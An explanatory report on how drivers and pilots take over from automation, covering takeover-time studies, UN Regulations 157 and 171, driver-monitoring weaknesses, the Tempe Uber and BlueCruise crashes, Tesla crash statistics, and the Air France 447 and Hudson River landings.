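All these times apply only when the car detects its own limits. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test of what happens when it does not. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden took 49 people round a test track in a car that seemed to drive itself. A safety driver in the passenger seat secretly steered it with a joystick behind a partition. The participants read books or answered e-mails, as Level 3 permits.

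In one study, drivers took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after the car asked them to take over. Later, the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane without warning, and no driver took over both safely and in time. Six took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the other lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all.

The test was harsh in one respect, because international rules restrict Level 3 lane-keeping systems to roads with a physical barrier between the two directions. The participants may also have trusted a testing company not to let them crash. Still, nobody can expect a fallback user who is reading to notice a gradual drift, so the car has to detect that kind of failure.

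In UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, 72 participants drove a simulated Level 3 car in light and heavy traffic, with and without warnings. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning.

### Better signals

Drivers take over modestly faster when a warning uses two senses instead of one. In a simulator experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), included in Liang and colleagues' review, people talking on the phone took over after 2.56 seconds with only a visual signal and after 2.11 seconds when a sound was added. Adding vibration as well did not help further.

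Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, paired a warning sound with a puff of peppermint. Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when the cue to release it came at the same time as the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when the cue came three seconds earlier. Technical problems left 33 usable trials from 18 people, too few to show whether peppermint helps anyone drive. Designers also do not know when a driver will perceive the smell, because it has to drift across the cabin.

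Giving notice in stages looks more promising. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 people in a simulator approached motorway exits where the automation would end. Some received a single takeover request. Others first received information about the coming exit, then a warning and finally a command. Those given staged notice looked at the road and took over sooner, with less mental effort. It helped most among women and among people who waited for the command before responding. The last result is relevant to the slowest drivers, because the earlier messages seem to have prepared people who did not visibly act on them.

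Like any early warning, staged notice works only for limits that the car can foresee.

### The handover in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to turn this evidence into fixed rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the Level 3 lane-keeping rule, covers the driver's readiness before any request to take over, as well as the handover. It predates the UN's broader 2026 rules on automated driving.

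While the system is on, it must check that the driver is available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The car must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

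These checks are loose enough to let a driver read, and they take time to detect one who dozes off. In the slowest case the regulation allows, the car takes 30 seconds to class the driver as unavailable, another 15 to issue a takeover demand and at least 10 more to start stopping by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels about two kilometres in those 55 seconds, still driving itself.

When the demand comes depends on the reason for it:

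- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it could still come to a standstill before the event if nobody responded.
- For an unplanned event, such as road works or heavy rain, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
- For a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, it must ask immediately.

The handover then follows a set sequence.

| Time after the demand | What the car does |
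|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both; switches off films and other diversions on its own screens; keeps driving |
| By 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds one that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop, if the driver has not responded |

As an exception, the car may start the automatic stop at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, but it must still try to hand over safely.

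After a takeover demand, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, either from a gaze at the road ahead or the mirrors or from the direction of the head. The driver can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Emergency braking stays available after the handover, as Kuehn and colleagues had recommended because some drivers in their study crashed or nearly crashed after taking over.

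Checking a driver's eyes as well as their hands is clearly better than checking the hands alone, but it cannot show whether the driver understands the situation. A driver can look straight ahead without having worked out which lane is blocked.

The ten seconds limit how soon the automatic stop may begin, but a hazard can still appear less than ten seconds ahead. If something falls onto the road five seconds ahead, the United Nations text requires the car to detect the collision risk and respond automatically.

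### Three drivers at two speeds

Suppose a lane is blocked and the car asks the driver to take over ten seconds before reaching the obstruction. It holds its speed until the driver takes over. A fast driver takes over after two seconds and a typical distracted driver after five, close to the average on DEKRA's track. A slow driver needs eight seconds, about the time it took for 90% of the Tetris players to switch off the automation.

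| Driver | Takeover time | Buffer | Covered before takeover, 60 km/h | Left, 60 km/h | Covered before takeover, 130 km/h | Left, 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 s | 8 s | 33 m | 133 m | 72 m | 289 m |
| Typical | 5 s | 5 s | 83 m | 83 m | 181 m | 181 m |
| Slow | 8 s | 2 s | 133 m | 33 m | 289 m | 72 m |

Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so all three drivers can stop in time. From 130 km/h it needs about 82 metres. The slow driver has only 72 metres left and hits the obstruction at about 44 km/h, even with full braking over the whole distance. A car approved under the regulation would itself have to brake for the obstruction, so the example shows only what the driver could do without help.

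The two-second buffer is enough at 60 km/h but too short at 130 km/h because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking to a stop from 60 km/h takes the distance the car would cover in one second at that speed, while braking from 130 km/h takes the distance it would cover in 2.3 seconds. A buffer set in seconds therefore has to grow with speed, even if the driver reacts just as quickly.

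The rule on planned events takes speed into account. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver to respond and then brakes to a stop needs 524 metres. This assumes braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in an automatic stop. At a steady 130 km/h, the car would cover 524 metres in 14.5 seconds, so a driver approaching a known exit has at least that long to take over. This raises the slow driver's buffer from 2 seconds to 6.5. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives the driver about 12 seconds.

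### Fixed or adaptive budgets

Drivers differ so much that any single warning time will be too short for some and longer than others need. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive warning time, where the car would predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation and add a suitable buffer.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) draws on a simulator experiment in which 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane seven seconds ahead. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers performed until they were asked to take over. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and smaller margins. Drivers did best when they had a buffer of five or six seconds, and most would have liked more than seven seconds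 in total.

The resulting rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver predicted to take over in two seconds would get a budget of 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to need six seconds would get 11.3. On average, these budgets were 13% closer to what the drivers said they wanted than the fixed seven seconds.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because every driver had the same seven seconds and could have a long buffer only by taking over quickly. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of a longer buffer from the advantage of being a quick driver. The comparison with a fixed budget also favours the adaptive rule, which gives nearly everyone more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have matched the drivers' wishes about as well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the participants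 experienced an adaptive budget.

Oddly, the rule also cuts the time budget from 9.35 to 8.40 seconds when a driver's predicted takeover time rises from 3.0 to 3.1 seconds.

Before it sends a takeover request, the car has to predict how long the driver will need to take over, which is difficult. Liang and colleagues judge in their review that traffic conditions and the position of the driver's hands and feet are well-tested predictors, while evidence on gaze tracking and on sensors for mental state is still emerging. The slowest drivers matter most, but they are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

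There is little evidence that too long a time budget makes results worse. The usual concern is that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it, and Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the budget grows, then worsen once it is much too long. In DEKRA's test, however, a request with no apparent cause made people watch the road more afterwards, about 44% of the time instead of 35%. A single false alarm differs from requests that always come too early, but staged notice could also address that problem, since the car can inform the driver early and save the command to take over for later.

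Giving a slow driver five seconds too few may also lead to a crash, which is far worse than the little reading time a quick driver loses when given five seconds too many. The safest use of prediction is therefore to lengthen a fixed minimum when the driver is holding a phone, the traffic is heavy or the car is going fast, and never to shorten it because the driver looks alert. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds on the road. A car could add to that whenever it detects a limit far enough ahead.

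Often the car will not recognise the problem early enough. To give the slow driver in the example a six-second buffer at 130 km/h, it would have to do so 14 seconds, or about 500 metres, in advance. A map can provide that much warning of an exit, and traffic data can often provide it for road works. Liang excludes adaptive budgets for a vehicle that brakes suddenly or an obstacle that enters the lane, because there is too little time to divide and the car has to respond by itself.

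## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

A car with Level 2 driver assistance may never send a takeover request, even when it is about to hit something. The software can fail to recognise a stopped vehicle without detecting an error, so the driver has to notice and correct the mistake unaided. The time available to respond starts when the hazard comes into view, and any time the driver then spends looking elsewhere reduces it.

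### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Drivers stay involved when they have to correct the car every few minutes, but become complacent when its mistakes are rare. Guy Mangiamele of AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates new cars, warns in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. At an average of 30 mph, 1,000 miles takes about 33 hours, or 120,000 seconds. If the mistake leaves three seconds to react, the driver has to be watching during those three.

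Better software may therefore leave the car no safer. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, which leaves one uncaught mistake every 10,000 miles. If an improved version makes a mistake every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the rate of uncaught mistakes is the same. These figures are invented, but the drop in detection is well established. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the crash, cites experiments in which people detected fewer of a system's failures when failures were rare.

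Drivers change their habits within weeks. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American insurers, lent Volvos with lane-centring to ten people for a month. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. Ten volunteers are too few to show how quickly the average owner relaxes, but Google saw a similar decline in attention among its employees in 2012. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system. The drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot was on than after they took over, and did not compensate with longer looks ahead.

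### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph in Tempe and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber intended the system to drive the car by itself along mapped routes, but it was still under development, so a paid operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in, the same job a Level 2 driver has.

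| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
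| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It kept reclassifying the woman as she walked steadily across the road, so it missed her sideways movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training course for operators included people doing so.

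Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking, the car waited while the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not alert her when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

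This rule withheld hard braking in the most dangerous cases, although a slower impact can save a life. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 14 mph, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to build up.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

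A camera facing the operator recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Records from the video service show that her account streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, enough to prevent the crash.

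### What Uber had taken away

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Arizona later prosecuted her. But the NTSB also concluded that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, and most of its criticism concerns protections that the company removed or failed to use.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague who might have seen the pedestrian or told her to put the phone away.

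Uber already had cameras filming its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a bonus for her performance. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The operator who watched television at work was one of many who broke the rules. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though it checked infrequently and mostly after a report of misconduct. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Strict rules and the threat of dismissal had not kept paid staff attentive, and private owners don't have an employer to impose either.

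Uber went back to two people per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second wait, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### How a car checks hands and eyes

Car makers use similar sensors to monitor their customers. The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, the car shows a warning after 15 seconds without any such force.

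Torque is easy to fake, and some owners have hung weights on the wheel to do so. The sensor can also miss a driver who is holding the wheel, because a light grip on a straight road may produce too little force to register. The more serious weakness is that a driver can keep one hand on the wheel while reading a phone held in the other.

A camera measures the driver's attention more directly. Ford's sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's face. Software estimates head position and eye direction, then works out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel or the central screen. Ford counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If they look elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car warns them. If they ignore the warning, the car adds sound and vibration and finally brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a complete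 stop.

Both methods usually work only while the assistance is on. In 2026, the American football coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Full Self-Driving for years, bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was driving. His Tesla veered into oncoming traffic, and he broke several bones. A camera that monitors the driver only during assisted driving cannot catch this kind of mistake, called a mode error.

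### The BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 showed the limits of camera monitoring. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, and two in Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a record of the San Antonio driver's gaze.

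In the last five seconds, that driver looked mostly at the central screen, where the car would have shown directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Ford's software rated him attentive and gave no warning, because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for just under five seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without hearing an alert, while spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere.

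The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB found that she was probably also using her phone. Ford's camera could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, so she could have used a phone in that position without a warning. The system was also not designed to detect drunkenness. She received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later the car recorded her eyes as back on the road.

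The drivers' attention was especially important because the car was least able to help in this situation. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that it has not detected moving, since its radar may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

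The NTSB asked Ford to detect when short glances away from the road add up, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The agency can only recommend such changes. Ford says in AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* that it is giving the recommendations serious consideration, and points out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

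### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already deals with some of these gaps. It covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States, and requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The original text left the rules for hands-free driving to later amendments.

Above 10 km/h, a car must issue a hands-on-wheel request within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the driver looks away, the warnings follow this timetable.

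| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Tell the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Make the warning stronger, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering at once |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop |

These are upper limits, and a manufacturer may act sooner. At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds.

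Like Ford's system, the regulation allows a glance of as little as 0.2 seconds to count as looking back at the road. But it requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road before the timer restarts. Such a strategy could have produced an alert in San Antonio. The regulation leaves the details to manufacturers, so its effect depends on how strictly the approval authority judges their choices.

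Escalating warnings make it unpleasant to ignore the car, but a driver can respond to each one and then go back to a film. A lock-out adds a lasting penalty. Under the regulation, if a driver's inattention forces the car to begin an emergency stop more than once, the car must lock the driver out of the system until the next time it starts. The manufacturer may set a stricter limit.

Other provisions are meant to keep drivers from relying on the system too much. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what it can do, and drivers must not be able to set it to routinely exceed the speed limit by a fixed amount. Ford's optional speed-limit feature allowed 20 mph over the limit. UNECE concedes that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly measure whether a driver is mentally engaged.

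### The Autopilot recall and later inquiries

The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has mostly acted after crashes by investigating whether a system is defective.

NHTSA's largest case led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely they could use the system. Tesla sent the cars a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Inattention was the main concern because in 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five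 seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and Tesla had made part of the remedy optional and easy to reverse. The agency began two further investigations into Full Self-Driving, one in October 2024 about crashes in glare, fog and dust, and another in October 2025 about cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Both concern the software's mistakes as well as the driver's attention, and a driver has to be watching to catch those mistakes.

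NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and expanded it in January 2025. WardsAuto and AutoGuide mentioned that inquiry when they covered the NTSB's findings in 2026. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require every new car with Level 2 automation to have driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse.

### Does monitoring prevent crashes?

Warnings change what drivers do with their hands and eyes. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond in time fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop the warnings, usually by nudging the wheel, but this does not show that they paid more attention to traffic.

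In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour before a stationary car or a large bag appeared in its path. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. A driver-monitoring camera would have rated all 21 as attentive. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid the object, and telling participants about the system's limits beforehand did not solve the problem. The proportion on public roads could be lower, because people on a closed track may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe.

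The Tempe crash also shows that a single warning can come too late. The operator's last look away lasted about five seconds. A system that used the full five seconds allowed under UN Regulation 171 would have warned her roughly when she looked up, one second before the crash. Monitoring would have had a better chance of preventing the crash if it had intervened earlier in the trip, when she looked away for 26.5 seconds. Repeated alarms or a lock-out might then have stopped her from watching the programme.

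The strongest case for monitoring is therefore that it can interrupt long lapses of attention and stop persistent offenders from using the system. There is little direct evidence that it reduces crashes. A convincing test would compare otherwise similar cars with strict and lax monitoring, over enough miles for serious crashes to occur in both groups.

### What crash reports leave out

American crash data do not yet allow that comparison. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These include any that kill someone, send anyone to hospital or set off an airbag. The reports can show a pattern, such as repeated collisions with stationary vehicles, and give investigators a place to start.

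But a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post in an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Its cars sent the company some driving data, but not a record of airbag deployments. A manufacturer whose cars send a record of every airbag deployment may appear to have more crashes only because it learns of more of them.

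Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records also limit what the public can learn from manufacturers' submissions. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and the 30-second rule includes crashes in which the driver had already switched the system off.

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how far people drove with the system on, or on which roads. Ford reported 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, which would be a very poor record over 10 million miles but a very good one over a billion.

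Tesla publishes crash rates per mile, which it presents as evidence that its supervised systems make driving safer. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one every 1.29 million miles in Teslas driven without it and one every 670,000 miles for American vehicles in general.

The groups differ in too many ways for the comparison to support that conclusion. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where everyone crashes less often per mile. Suppose that cars crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference to either rate.

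| | Share of miles on motorways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 1.54 million |
| System off | 30% | 0.65 million |

The system would appear to make the car more than twice as safe even if it prevented no crashes. Drivers also tend to switch it off when conditions get difficult, so some of the riskiest miles are counted as driven without it. The national average is also hard to compare with Tesla's figures, because it includes much older cars without emergency braking and counts crashes that the police recorded, while Tesla counts those that set off an airbag or another restraint.

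Comparing similar cars with and without the system removes some of these differences. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino that did this for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. After allowing for factors such as headlights, the study found that cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 systems in these cars are much less capable than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how often current software makes mistakes. It suggests, however, that a safety benefit attributed to driver assistance may come from the emergency braking sold with it.

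## How pilots take over, and what a second pilot adds

Airline pilots are better prepared than drivers to take over from a machine. They rehearse emergencies in simulators, they stay at the controls, and a second pilot may notice what they miss. However, an autopilot can switch off without notice, such as when its sensors fail, and the crew then has to fly the aircraft while working out what has gone wrong.

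### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention jumps to the source. This usually passes within seconds, but in that time a pilot may pull hard on the controls or forget a half-finished task. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected. An airspeed reading that makes no sense is enough to cause it, even without a loud noise.

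Startle delays a diagnosis because the pilot briefly cannot think clearly. Surprise can delay it for much longer, because the pilot has to give up one explanation of events and find another. Until then, the pilot may be tempted to fit new readings to the old explanation or dismiss them as false.

Simulator training helps less than it might, because pilots usually know what is coming. In 2013 a NASA psychologist and two airline pilots published a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had rehearsed them. When the same emergencies happened unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots.

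Dutch researchers found something similar in 2017, when they had 20 airline pilots recover from one stall they expected and one they did not. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. All the pilots had practised the recovery beforehand, but more of them failed to follow its steps when the stall surprised them. Both experiments were small, and they probably understate the problem, because people in a simulator already partly expect trouble.

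### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying had 807 hours on the A330, and the one monitoring had 4,479.

Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust. They also switched to a mode in which the software no longer prevented a stall.

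| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft rolls to the right. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 25 | The monitoring pilot sees that they are climbing and tells his colleague to descend |
| 31 | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
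| About 61 | All the airspeed displays agree again |
| 92 | The monitoring pilot takes control, and his colleague takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The original fault lasted about a minute and left the aircraft flyable. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the readings came back. The thrust needed some adjustment, but the nose would have stayed nearly level without input from the pilot.

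French investigators found the pilot's first pull on the sidestick fairly easy to explain. An alarm had startled him in turbulence, the aircraft was rolling, and his display may have shown a loss of about 300 feet. They could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. Guidance bars on his display had vanished and then reappeared, at times indicating that he should raise the nose. He may also have believed the aircraft was too fast, since he later reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

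The cockpit gave the crew little help. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message reported this. Instead, the screen listed consequences of the disagreement, which the monitoring pilot read out. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

That warning became misleading once the stall was severe. The system rejected its angle readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped again.

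The second pilot helped for a while. His calls to descend led his colleague to lower the nose, and 42 seconds after the autopilot disconnected the wing was still meeting the air at a safe angle. But he gave no target for the nose angle and soon went back to trying to identify the fault. He also couldn't easily see what his colleague was doing, because the two sidesticks on an Airbus do not move together. Neither pilot explained his intentions, so each had little to check the other's actions against.

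The captain came back to two colleagues who told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had not been there for the climb that caused the stall, and the stall warning was now starting and stopping. The investigators thought it was very difficult for him to diagnose the problem. By then only a crew that fully understood the situation might have saved the aircraft.

This crew was unlucky, but its mistakes were not unusual. In earlier incidents where aircraft lost their speed readings while cruising, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. The safety case for the aircraft relied on pilots steadying it first and then quickly identifying the fault. Assumptions about how pilots would react also mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. French prosecutors later brought Air France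 and Airbus to trial, but the investigators' recommendations dealt largely with training and cockpit design.

### Skills that pilots rarely use

Neither co-pilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude. In the thin air at cruising altitude, the wing is much closer to stalling than it is lower down, so control movements have to be gentle. Pilots get almost no practice at this in service because airliners normally cruise on autopilot.

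The flying pilot's logbook shows how little a long-haul pilot flies by hand at any height. In six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, that came to less than three hours, under 1% of the total. His colleague had not landed an A330 for more than two months before the trip, and had flown the outward journey to keep his qualification valid. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

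The two co-pilots had never learned to fly by hand in the cruise, so lost skill is only part of the explanation. Their case is closer to Bainbridge's worry that later generations would never acquire the manual skills. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

Training has changed since then. In the United States, the change was prompted by a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, in which the captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls during a stall. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, this fitted the goal he had learned in training, which was to keep the aircraft level. The NTSB called for pilots to practise full, unexpected stalls, including ones in which the autopilot disconnects. The FAA issued new guidance in 2012 and changed its training rules in 2013.

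Full-stall training needs simulators that behave like a stalled aircraft, but engineers have limited data because test pilots rarely stall airliners fully. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes tests of three models in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. One used aerodynamic calculations, wind-tunnel data and the opinion of a test pilot who had stalled the real aircraft, instead of flight-test measurements.

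Practising a full stall also requires pilots to fly deliberately past warnings that they must obey at once in normal service. *Negative transfer of training*, a Dutch simulator study for the FAA, compared a group that trained in a moving scenario with one whose training involved freezing the simulator. Most of the differences were only trends, but the moving scenario seemed to make pilots better at recognising a stall, while the other group tended to push the nose down more aggressively when a stall surprised them.

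Varied training looks more promising. In another Dutch experiment, published in 2018, pilots trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a new, unexpected problem than pilots trained with predictable ones. The two groups performed equally well on the control tests, so an airline that tests pilots only on rehearsed exercises might miss the benefit.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese 2,818 feet above the ground, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the timing of what followed.

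Eight seconds after the strike, the captain turned on the engine ignition. Two seconds later he started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. At 12 seconds he said "my aircraft" and took over from the first officer, who had been flying. At 17 seconds he asked for the checklist for a double engine failure, which the first officer already had out. At 22 seconds he reported that they were turning back towards LaGuardia.

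He soon changed his mind. When a controller offered him a runway there 54 seconds after the strike, he said they were unable to reach it and might end up in the Hudson River. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but ruled it out a little over two minutes after the strike. The aircraft came down on the river about 80 seconds later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

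The two pilots divided the work. The captain flew, talked to the controllers and chose where to land, while the first officer tried to restart the engines and later read out the height and speed. They had no time to discuss every decision, so each watched and listened to the other. Near the end the captain asked the first officer if he had any ideas, and he said he did not.

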